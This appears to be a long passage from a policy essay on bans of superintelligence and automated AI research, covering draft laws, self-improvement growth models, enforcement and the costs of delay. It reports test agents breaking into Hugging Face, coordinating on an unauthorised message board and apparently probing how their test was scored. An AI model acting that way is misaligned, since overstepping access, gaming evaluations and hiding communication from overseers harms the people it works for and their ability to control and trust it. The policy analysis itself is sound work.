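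Licensing works best when companies keep their models on their own servers, where they can watch for customers building agents. Aguirre assumes that once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, people will remove any safeguard that can be removed.

Designers could make conversion harder. Aguirre mentions training models to be poor at planning, or to avoid questions about what to do. Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of Scientist AI estimate the harm from each question and answer, and block any whose estimated harm exceeds a set level. They add that this guard must be at least as capable as the system it guards, and that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

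Together these measures would probably prevent most accidental conversions and discourage many commercial ones. They would do much less to stop a developer or government that already has the model and is determined to run it as an agent, because the owner can remove the guard. Enforcing a ban on autonomy against such an owner requires inspectors who can see how people are running a model long after its training.

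### Seven hundred of 1,200 agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were clearly autonomous. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents under test took part. They communicated on an unauthorised message board.

It is less clear which of Aguirre's rules would have covered them. They carried out a long task without supervision and were probably general, but the attack doesn't show whether they met his standard for intelligence. If they were strong in only two of these properties, OpenAI would have had to register the model before training, but might not have needed a safety case, because the attack arose from a test. If they were strong in all three, officials would have reviewed OpenAI's security plan before training began and might have noticed that it was inadequate.

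The behavioural lines apply more clearly to the attack itself. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists "breaking into computer systems" among the things AI must not do, and the agents did that. The line on copying is harder to apply, because OpenAI was running the agents in its own test, and their number alone doesn't show that any of them copied themselves. They gained access they weren't supposed to have, though METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. It is debatable whether this access "unduly" increased their power.

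The termination principle would have been little help at first, because an off switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI says it linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

A ban also has to specify whether it applies to the model, the agent or the group. The model is the easiest to regulate, because it is a file that an authority can order a company to delete or lock away. But about 500 agents in the same test didn't join the attack. If they ran on the same model as the others, the model alone didn't determine how each agent behaved. A rule about individual agents would separate the 700 that joined from the 500 that didn't, but it could miss a group in which each member does something minor, such as passing on a password, and no member breaks into anything alone.

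Treating the group as the object fits the attack better, but then someone has to decide which agents belong to it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the "self" an AI tries to preserve could be a set of goals shared by many copies. On that view, if OpenAI had given all 1,200 agents the same goal, they might count as one self, including the 500 that stayed out of the attack.

Aguirre's method for counting operations offers a more practical test. It traces an AI's output back through every computation that could have changed it, including the work of other AIs, and stops where a person has significantly altered the input. Agents that influence one another through a message board would therefore count together. He estimates that GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second to match the speed of human thought. At that rate, 1,200 agents would use 3.6 × 10¹⁸, which is above his threshold for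 reporting to a regulator but less than 4% of his cap, which about 33,000 agents would reach. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI's agents may have used much more computing power each. But a group could evidently do serious damage while staying well within the limit.

The test may also include too much. If two companies' agents negotiate a contract by email, each affects what the other writes, so they would count as one system until a person stepped in. Aguirre would allow some combinations of AI. He recommends building powerful tools from many limited parts, provided that people can follow what passes between them. Inspectors who applied that condition to OpenAI's test would have had to look for the message board, which they could not have found by counting training operations or testing one agent at a time.

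## Defining it by self-improvement

Inspectors are more likely to find a hidden message board if the agents using it don't become more capable during the inspection. But agents that do AI research might help build a better model by summer, which would help build another by autumn, and a safety test designed in spring would soon be out of date. Some proposals therefore restrict the process of AI building better AI, as well as the systems it produces.

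The argument for defining the ban by self-improvement is that, if self-improvement runs fast enough, it could take models from well below a limit on ability to far above it within weeks.

### A population of AI researchers

In 1951 Alan Turing suggested that a machine with human abilities "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The mathematician I. J. Good later used the term "intelligence explosion" for a machine redesigning itself in a rapid cycle. Hendrycks and colleagues replace Good's single machine with a population of AIs that design the next generation together. They define an intelligence recursion as fully autonomous AI research, so the term does not cover a company whose engineers only use AI to help them.

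They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Ten thousand copies of it would do as much work as a million people. Experiments would still need time and chips, so they don't assume that progress would be a million times faster. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that people who started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it. Safeguards for present models are unreliable, and nobody can run repeated large-scale tests of the later stages without risking the disaster the tests are meant to prevent. Even good safeguards would need constant revision, because each generation of AI would bring new problems. Their conclusion is a judgment, and they don't calculate the probability. But their point about testing is strong, since engineers usually make new technology safe by letting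 it fail on a small scale first.

The same process could also give one state dominance over the others. Even if it were not explosive, a steady lead in research might be enough to outpace every rival. That prospect could lead governments to take risks they would otherwise refuse. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control.

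Because it could lead to either outcome, the recursion is their main example of what MAIM, their deterrence scheme, is meant to stop.

### Whether the process speeds up

AI that improves AI will not necessarily improve it faster and faster. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats this as a general question about positive feedback, which produces accelerating growth only under certain conditions. Better AI does research faster, but later discoveries take more work because the easy ones come first. Progress accelerates only if the first effect is stronger than the second.

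The simplest model has a single number, r. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, the quality of the software doubles r times. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that AI twice as good does research twice as fast. To double the quality again, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. The AI doing the work is twice as fast as before, so

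time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, this ratio is about 0.89, and each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. If r is 0.8, the ratio is about 1.19 and progress slows down. If r is exactly 1, the pace is constant. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

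| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | equally long | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 2 days | 1.3 years |

With r at 1.2, a regulator who tested every new model could probably keep up for the first few years. With r at 3.6, the last five doublings would together take about five weeks, so the software could become 32 times better between two of the six-monthly reviews in the British draft.

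Nobody knows r well enough to rule out either case. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated it for Forethought at between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. At 0.4, the third doubling alone would take four years. They also expected r to fall as software approached its physical limits. They thought it about 60% likely that the process would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten. r can also differ from one kind of software to another. An earlier study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho put it at roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish.

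The estimates are uncertain partly because researchers have to infer r from a period when people did the research and the number of chips was growing quickly. If progress came mostly from having more chips for experiments, a million AI researchers sharing the existing chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in 2025 with data from four AI companies. Extra researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computing power in one version of their model, but not in the version that accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments.

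Even with a low r, a regulator could have very little time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months, but replacing human researchers with far more numerous AI ones could make research much faster at once. If research became ten times as fast on the first day, every time in the table would shrink to a tenth. With r at 0.8, progress would slow down throughout, but the ten doublings would still take only about fifteen months, roughly as long as with r at 3.6 and no initial jump.

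*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes full automation, in which AI does all the research, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI can speed up AI progress even if the supply of human researchers and chips stops growing. People often confuse the two. Nine economists wrote the paper, and two of them said in a note for METR (2026) that they wanted to know whether to expect AI capabilities to grow faster than they have over the past five years. They avoid defining recursive self-improvement as a technology that contributes to its own improvement, because almost every technology does.

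If r is 0.8, research can be fully automated without progress accelerating. Progress can also accelerate without full automation. Suppose that people still do part of the research, so that making AI twice as good multiplies total research speed by only the square root of 2, a 41% increase. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates if r is above 2. A ban that applied only when no human was involved could therefore come too late. It might also stop fully automated research that would have slowed down by itself.

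Legislators couldn't write r into a statute, because researchers can't measure it reliably and could learn its value for fully automated research only by running such research. Drafters of bans on self-improvement have instead focused on what people in the laboratory are doing.

### Approval and assistance

The Beijing red line on self-improvement requires "explicit human approval and assistance". IDAIS extended this to creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so a developer couldn't avoid the rule by giving the improved model a new name. A large model that trained a much weaker one for a phone would not break the rule. The word "assistance" makes the rule stricter, because signing a form would count as approval but not as help. But the statement doesn't specify how much help is enough, so pressing a button to start the training run might count.

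Developers could use tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems would not cross the red line. Countries could refuse market access to AI from places whose rules an international audit found inadequate. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* describes senior Chinese officials as enthusiastic when the scientists presented the proposal to them. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the group's later London declaration concentrated on cyberattacks and biological misuse, and treated loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI as one of the broader challenges ahead.

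ControlAI's draft is more precise. It names only one accelerant, automated AI research, which Clause 6 defines as aiming to enable AI systems to do AI research "to a substantial extent" while acting with "material autonomy". This research can include choosing hypotheses, generating training data and designing chips.

A system has material autonomy if it "determines or materially influences" the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these "in advance of each material stage" of the work.

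Suppose an engineer wants to train models faster. If she chooses five methods and an agent only carries out the experiments, the agent doesn't meet the first part. If the agent suggests the methods and she approves them before it starts, the agent meets the first part but not the second, so the work is still legal. If she leaves the agent to choose methods, test them and build on the best results overnight, it probably meets both. Reading its report in the morning wouldn't change this, because she has to give approval in advance.

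The test depends heavily on what counts as a "stage", which the draft doesn't define. An engineer might treat a week of experiments as one stage and approve a general plan at the start, but a prosecutor could argue that each change of method began a new stage. If the prosecutor is right, an agent that tries hundreds of ideas a day would need hundreds of approvals a day, and the engineer would soon stop reading the requests.

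Elsewhere in the draft, inspectors must disregard "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when they judge whether an AI can hack or manipulate people independently. Clause 6 contains no such phrase, so a court might accept a signature from someone who hadn't understood the proposal. Repeating the phrase in clause 6 would be an easy improvement, though a court would still have to decide how carefully an engineer must read a proposal before signing it.

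Armies face a similar problem. The U.S. Treasury Secretary said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, although no written statement from the talks included this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations. Engineers racing a rival company would be under less pressure than these commanders, but they would have far more decisions to approve.

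Clause 14 of ControlAI's draft makes it an offence to intentionally engage in automated AI research. The maximum penalties are the same as for developing superintelligence: life in prison for an individual, and for a company a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if it continues. The draft also treats such research as a way of facilitating superintelligence, which is a separate offence. Because the ban applies to an objective, a company could break the law by trying to automate research even if its agents turned out to be useless.

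The clause also covers work intended to make AI safer. Its list of research activities includes "evaluation methods", so a laboratory that let agents design their own safety tests could be committing the offence. Ngo suggests that AGI might speed up alignment research, but using it this way would be legal only if people approved each stage. Good intentions are no defence to a charge of facilitating superintelligence. The drafters had a reason to be strict, since a company could describe almost any research as safety work, and an agent that can do safety research can probably do other AI research too. But if people can't solve alignment without a lot of help from AI, as some researchers believe, this part of the ban would prevent the work that might one day make the ban unnecessary.

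Some harmless software might be illegal too. Engineers have long used programs that try many designs for a small neural network and keep the best, without asking anyone about each design. Such a program could meet both parts of the autonomy test even if the network only filtered spam. Its owner could argue that it isn't an accelerant, because a better spam filter doesn't make superintelligence significantly more likely. A court might accept that, or it might decide that Parliament had settled the question by naming automated AI research as an accelerant.

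### Where laboratories are now

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes how the company's own work changed. Until 2023 its staff wrote code by hand. They then used chatbots for short pieces of code, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit whole files. By May 2026, according to the company, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code in its products and research. But writing code is only part of research, and people may have decided what all of that code should do.

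In September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic gave a figure more relevant to a ban. Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. An AI that leads a piece of work very likely influences its methods, so it would meet the first part of the British test. Whether it met the second part would depend on the kind of supervision, which the 26% figure doesn't specify. The work would be legal if the supervisors approved each stage before it began, but it might not be if they only watched and stepped in when something went wrong.

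The company also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace, which is roughly what one would expect from the 26%. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the pace this way, AI would have to eliminate half of the time. The calculation is crude because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and 26% of the work may not take 26% of the hours.

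The type of work matters too. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps improve an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent researchers have observed that agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, agents could lead a quarter of the projects and contribute much less than a quarter of the progress, because people would have finished the easy projects quickly anyway. Agents' share of projects could also rise fast and then stop once only the hard ones were left.

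In November, Schlangen cited a METR estimate that the rate of improvement on well-specified tasks had doubled, which suggests a greater effect. This may not contradict Anthropic's own finding, since models can improve faster on such tasks than on the vaguer parts of research. Both figures cover a short period, and a few months of fast progress could have other causes.

OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene.

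Under ControlAI's draft, it would not be enough for people to set an AI system's priorities, because the draft also covers designs and methods. An AI intern that was given an objective by a person and then chose its own experiments for three days would probably meet both parts of the test. OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that system chose its own methods without approval, a British prosecutor could use the published target as evidence of intent. The law would apply to such work only if a substantial part of it took place in the United Kingdom, so Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would probably be the most exposed company.

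OpenAI's spending also shows how quickly its researchers have taken up agents. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, describes a chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. An inspector could check this kind of spending in a company's accounts, although a fourfold rise doesn't mean four times as many discoveries.

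The Beijing rule is more lenient. People at both companies approve and assist the research in some way, so the laboratories have probably not crossed its line, but the rule concerns what a system is able to do, which outsiders cannot easily tell. Neither company is running an intelligence recursion as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, since people still direct the work. A British court might therefore convict a laboratory for research that would not yet justify sabotage under MAIM. The earlier British line leaves more time to react, but it would also stop much research that may never lead to runaway progress.

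### Slowing the process instead

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* also calls for slowing recursive self-improvement.

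A slowdown has a clear advantage over the British ban because nobody has to decide when an agent's influence on a method becomes "material". Laboratories could keep using agents, including for safety research, as long as the whole process left people enough time to test each model and improve their safeguards. If r turned out to be low, the world would also have given up fewer of AI's benefits than under a ban.

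The disadvantage is that a slower process can still accelerate. If every company halved the speed of its automated research, each doubling in the simple model would take twice as long, but doubling times would still shrink by the same ratio. With r at 3.6, the ten doublings would take two and a half years instead of fifteen months, and the last five would still fit into about ten weeks. To hold the pace steady, companies would have to leave more of their AI's research ability unused every year, and the reward for breaking the agreement would grow at the same rate.

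Companies might not keep to such an agreement for long. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is Meta's chief AI officer, sounded more worried in an essay on 22 November. As VOA reports, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and wanted researchers to leave the "default path".

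Governments could make a slowdown compulsory, but the American government has shown little interest in doing so. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, although he also called for watching it carefully. That attitude is as much an obstacle to Amodei's third step as to an international ban.

Amodei's first step depends less on governments and could be useful under either policy. An outsider can measure a company's computing power, and sometimes its spending, but can't see whether an engineer approved an experiment before an agent began it, as an evaluator working in the laboratory could. The evaluators Amodei has invited in to help pace development could therefore also collect the evidence needed to enforce a ban on automated research, if they had access to the agents' logs and permission to report what they found.

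## Who may build it and when the ban ends

An evaluator who finds AI agents choosing their own experiments still has to check whether the laboratory has permission, because it might have an exemption or the ban might already have expired.

### Four rules about who may build

Under the British and American bills, nobody may build superintelligence. ControlAI's British bill applies its prohibitions to the Crown, which matters because British statutes usually don't cover the government unless they mention it. Without that clause, the army could perhaps have built superintelligence legally. The American bill, by Sanders and Casar, bars every "person or entity" from building it. American courts usually presume that "person" excludes the government, so whether a Pentagon project would be legal might depend on how the bill defines "entity".

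Under the British draft, someone charged with intentionally developing superintelligence can't defend themselves by showing that they meant well or followed a voluntary code of practice for limiting the risk. Casar also criticised voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call.

ControlAI is a little more lenient towards a developer accused of recklessness. The court must consider any extra precautions the developer took, but only if they were meant to prevent a superintelligence, not to manage an existing one. For example, removing hacking manuals from the training data might help the developer in court, but installing a better off switch would not.

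A second group of proposals would allow only one international body to develop advanced AI. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such a body in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Member states would support the consortium's laboratory together, share the benefits fairly and enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development. Companies could go on building narrow AI. Hausenloy and his co-authors don't address whether governments would agree to this.

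A consortium with the sole legal right to build superintelligence has no lawful competitor, so it can stop when a test goes badly. The drawback is that anyone else who ran the same code on the same chips would be violating the ban, even though the consortium's own use would count as a public service.

Miotti also founded ControlAI, whose British draft has no exemption for an international laboratory. The two plans are only partly incompatible, because the draft doesn't punish activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom. A British scientist could work for a consortium in Geneva, but the consortium couldn't open a branch in Oxford. The draft would also require the Home Secretary to seek a treaty forbidding superintelligence to "all parties", which leaves no obvious room for a joint project.

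In a pivotal act, whoever stops everyone else from building uncontrolled superintelligence is exempt from the ban. That actor would normally use a limited AI built for the task, so it might not need a superintelligence. But no one grants this exemption or can withdraw it.

MAIM has no formal exemptions, but in practice any state can proceed if its rivals choose not to sabotage its project. They might leave it alone because the project looks hopeless, or because the state has so many missiles that they are afraid to attack its datacenters. The second kind of state is the one it is most important for MAIM to stop.

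If a laboratory in Singapore started training a system that everyone behind these proposals would call a superintelligence, the American and British bills would not apply to it, although both would commit their governments to seeking a worldwide ban. The consortium's members would shut the project down unless it was their own. Someone carrying out a pivotal act might destroy the laboratory's chips. Under MAIM, the project's survival would depend on how seriously the American and Chinese governments took it.

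### Penalties for building it anyway

The American bill's "corporate death penalty" would dissolve a company, cancel its charter and permanently bar it from doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

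The British maximum sentence is life in prison. When sentencing, a judge would have to consider the offender's seniority and what they did to limit the risk, so voluntary safeguards could shorten a prison term even if they were not a defence to the charge. The court would also have to confiscate the models, training data, code and chips involved, including every copy, and normally order their destruction.

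These penalties might not deter a company that expects superintelligence to make it stronger than the state, since it would have little reason to fear losing its charter. They can do more to deter the investors and engineers the company needs, most of whom would expect to be in prison long before it gained that power.

Harsh penalties can also discourage people from admitting mistakes. An engineer who found that a model had become far more capable than intended might delete the evidence rather than risk a life sentence. ControlAI's draft therefore requires a self-reporting scheme for accidents, open to people who took the prescribed precautions. Someone who reports another person's offence before coming under investigation could also face reduced liability. These provisions seem essential, because the authorities would want to hear of an accident within hours.

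### Who decides that a ban is over

Sanders and Casar call their ban permanent, and ControlAI's draft has no expiry date. But a later Congress or Parliament could repeal either ban without any evidence that superintelligence had become safe. A permanent national ban could therefore end sooner than a treaty ban with strict conditions for lifting it.

The temporary pause in the American bill would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A president could shorten the pause by filling posts quickly and approving weak rules, or lengthen it by leaving posts unfilled, regardless of what researchers had learned about controlling AI.

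ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. A fixed period avoids arguments about whether the evidence supports ending the ban, but superintelligence may still be unsafe to build when the period ends. ControlAI wants people to use the time to build stable international institutions and then a proper science of intelligence. The twenty years therefore look more like a target for how long the safeguards must hold than a date on which building becomes legal. If a treaty did use them as an expiry date, companies could plan to have their chips ready by then.

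MIRI's agreement would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest four conditions:

- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field.
- There is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
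- A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with due caution.

The last condition resembles the consortium. MIRI's agreement would thus forbid everyone from building superintelligence now but might later allow a single body to build it, so the first two rules differ partly in timing.

The first condition is harder to satisfy than it looks, because researchers would build their track record on systems too weak to overpower anyone. Scher and colleagues warn that far harder problems may appear only when people could no longer recover from a failure. The halt would also keep researchers from training the more capable models they might learn most from. Some people who favour a slower approach would rather keep developing AI, up to the most capable systems that people can reliably control, and use those systems for safety research. Scher and colleagues answer that early AGIs might be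 too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to help.

Even if the condition were met, the United States and China would both have to be convinced of it, because each can veto lasting changes to MIRI's limits. The country that was behind when the halt began might doubt the evidence for reasons unrelated to safety, while the country that was ahead might accept it too soon.

The Superintelligence Statement, an open letter of October 2025, sets two conditions for lifting the ban, broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. It doesn't specify who would decide whether either is met. A survey could measure scientific opinion, but someone would have to choose the scientists, and many of those who know most about advanced AI work for companies that want to build superintelligence. The consensus must be that development "will be done safely and controllably", which is a prediction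 about what the builders will do. A proof that some method works wouldn't be enough if scientists expected companies to apply it carelessly.

Public buy-in is easier to measure within one country, by a poll or a referendum. But a superintelligence built in California would affect people in Nigeria, and it is unclear whether they would have a vote. The result would also depend on how the question was worded, since people might welcome a machine that cures cancer and reject one that outperforms all humans, even if both descriptions fit the same machine. Still, public buy-in matters because experts' ability to judge whether a risk is small does not give them the right to accept it for everybody else.

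The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March 2026, is much clearer about who decides. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI datacenters until Congress had passed laws meeting a list of requirements and one of those laws expressly ended the moratorium, so nobody could argue that the ban had lapsed by itself. But the requirements include sharing AI companies' wealth, protecting jobs, keeping electricity bills down and avoiding harm to the climate, and a society could solve the problem of control completely without meeting them.

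Other conditions would be even harder to test. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, the Bishop of Hereford argued for a moratorium until people could build wisdom and love into machines and shut them down safely (Hansard, 2026). An inspector could check for safe shutdown more easily than for wisdom or love.

### Existential security and the long reflection

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* gives a reason for delay that would remain even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen through extinction or through a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. He estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years, the largest of any risk he considers.

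His plan for humanity has three stages. The first is to reach existential security, where risk is low and stays low.

The hardest requirement is that the risk stays low. If it were 1% in every century, humanity would have about an even chance of lasting 7,000 years, since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. If it started at 1% and halved each century, the total risk over all future time would be under 2%. A treaty that keeps the annual risk small but constant would therefore give people more time but not lasting security. They would have to keep improving the safeguards or replace the treaty with something more durable.

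The second stage is the long reflection, in which people who are no longer in immediate danger work out what kind of future they want. Ord hopes they would find the best answer, or at least one that careful reflection would lead people to share. If some disagreements remained, they would look for a future that was reasonably good according to each view. In the third stage, humanity would begin to achieve its potential.

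In Ord's view, people would need enough confidence in the general direction before each step that might be irreversible, though he does not expect everyone to stop what they are doing until philosophers finish. Building superintelligence could easily be such a step, because an obedient superintelligence might make its owners' present values permanent. Those values might be badly mistaken, as the values of slave-owning societies were. On this view, even with proof that the machine would follow instructions, people would still need to work out what the instructions should be.

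Ord doesn't want the restrictions to last forever either. He argues that a permanent freeze on technology would probably be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never reach its potential. A ban on superintelligence fits his plan by helping humanity get through the first stage and keep its options open during the second. *The Precipice* contains no draft ban, so readers have to infer when one should end. The most natural answer is once risk is lastingly low and people have made a considered choice to go ahead. That is a stricter condition than the open letter's buy-in, since a burst of enthusiasm after an impressive demonstration wouldn't count.

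Britain's limit on embryo research is a small precedent for deciding before a technology arrives. In the Lords debate, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath repeated a point by Baroness Harding about the Warnock committee, which proposed in the 1980s that nobody should experiment on human embryos beyond fourteen days. Scientists could then keep embryos alive for only two days. By 2016 they had reached about thirteen, and some asked for a longer limit. The early decision gave people decades to discuss the question calmly, but they discussed it most seriously once the limit began to restrict research. Superintelligence would also be far more valuable to governments and companies than embryo research beyond fourteen days.

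The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped develop the idea of the long reflection, describes a "lock-in paradox" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). To keep anyone from fixing humanity's values too early, people would first have to fix some institutions and rules in place. The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2021 post, *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea*, that only a powerful world government could hold back irreversible changes throughout a long reflection, and that such a government might never give up that control. This is a serious objection to a reflection lasting many centuries, but a weaker one to a delay of a few decades, which existing governments could perhaps manage by treaty.

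More recent work puts less weight on a single long pause. MacAskill has suggested aiming for "viatopia", a society on course for a very good future even though nobody yet knows what that future is. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI might produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. Governments would have to move just as fast on questions such as who owns resources in space and whether digital minds have rights. This is an argument for more time, but slowing the fastest years or preparing for them could provide much of the benefit before humanity agrees on its final goals.

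### The lives lost through delay

A ban would also delay any benefits of superintelligence. Around 170,000 people die every day, so about 1.2 billion would die during a twenty-year ban. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and stop ageing, many of them might have lived for a very long time without the ban.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now, and compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it. In his simplest example, people have about 40 years left on average if nobody builds it, and could expect about 1,400 if it goes well, because they would keep the low death rate of healthy young adults. Building it would then increase average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

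That compares building it immediately with never building it, whereas most proposals would only postpone it. About 0.75% of people die each year, so a twenty-year delay would mean that roughly 14% of people alive today would die before they could benefit from superintelligence. The ban would improve a randomly chosen person's chance of surviving to a good outcome only if it reduced the risk of catastrophe enough to outweigh those deaths.

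| Risk if built now | Risk must fall below this after 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | no reduction is enough |
| 25% | 22% | 13% |
| 50% | 48% | 42% |
| 95% | 94.8% | 94.2% |

By this measure, someone who puts the risk at 10% would reject a twenty-year ban even if it eliminated the risk, while someone as pessimistic as MIRI would accept one that cut the risk by less than one percentage point. Much of the disagreement over long bans may therefore be about how dangerous superintelligence is and how much safer waiting could make it, rather than how to value the lives lost in the meantime.

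Bostrom's fuller models account for progress in safety, a preference for sooner benefits, and the lower value of extra years to people who already have many. Accepting a high risk is still often the best choice in these models. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly to a system with AGI's abilities and then pause briefly before using it fully. During the pause, researchers could study the real system. MIRI would instead stop before such a system exists. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test, and a more capable system might act before the pause ends.

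A much longer delay can be worthwhile if future generations count. Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing over all time, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) adds that bringing all progress forward by a year may gain nothing in the long run if it also brings forward the technologies that could end humanity. On these views a twenty-year delay is trivial, though most people who are now eighty would die before it ended.

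Bostrom's case has weaknesses even if only people alive today are considered. Narrow AI could provide some of the medical benefits during a ban, which is one reason MIRI's agreement protects it. It is also far from certain that superintelligence would end ageing quickly. Patients normally consent to dangerous operations, but a few companies or governments would make this decision for eight billion people, many of whom would presumably refuse a large chance of immediate death for themselves and their children.

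Delay could also increase other dangers, if superintelligence would have helped to deal with them. Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about one in thirty over the century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.7% in twenty years, which is a real risk but much smaller than his estimate for AI.

### The power of whoever enforces it

A ban strong enough to last for decades needs inspectors in datacenters, records of who owns chips and some knowledge of what researchers are working on. A government could use the same tools against journalists or political opponents. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara raised a more basic objection in the Lords debate, that inquiry and discovery are too much a part of human nature for the government to suppress the development of superintelligence.

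Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian governments could abuse parts of their agreement. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company managed to build a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. To limit abuse, they propose sharing control between countries, keeping legal powers narrow and being open about how inspectors use those powers.

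The comparison is persuasive against a world that races to build an obedient machine and succeeds. It is less persuasive against a slowdown or licensing, which might need fewer powers than a full halt. Control would also be shared only narrowly while just two governments sat on the agreement's council.

The danger depends heavily on who is exempt from the ban. If nobody may build superintelligence, the enforcers have inspectors and perhaps bombers, but no superintelligence. An exempt consortium would have superintelligence and the power to stop everyone else from building it, so its members would need some way to restrain the consortium after it succeeded. A state or company that carried out a pivotal act would have similar power but no members to restrain it.

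### What happens on the first day afterwards

Progress made during a ban may also take effect all at once when the ban ends. If a treaty limited only the size of training runs and algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a training run after ten years would match one about 59,000 times larger at the start of the ban (3¹⁰). Factories would also have made more and better chips. When the ban ended, companies could make a much larger leap than any they had made before it, and their safety tests would be ten years out of date.

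This is an exaggeration, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, which the ban would prevent. MIRI's limits on research would slow them further. If algorithms improved by 20% a year instead, they would be about six times better after ten years. Governments could also lift the ban gradually. If they tripled a limit of 10²⁴ operations each year, it would reach 10²⁷ in about six years, and they could stop raising it if a new model behaved badly.

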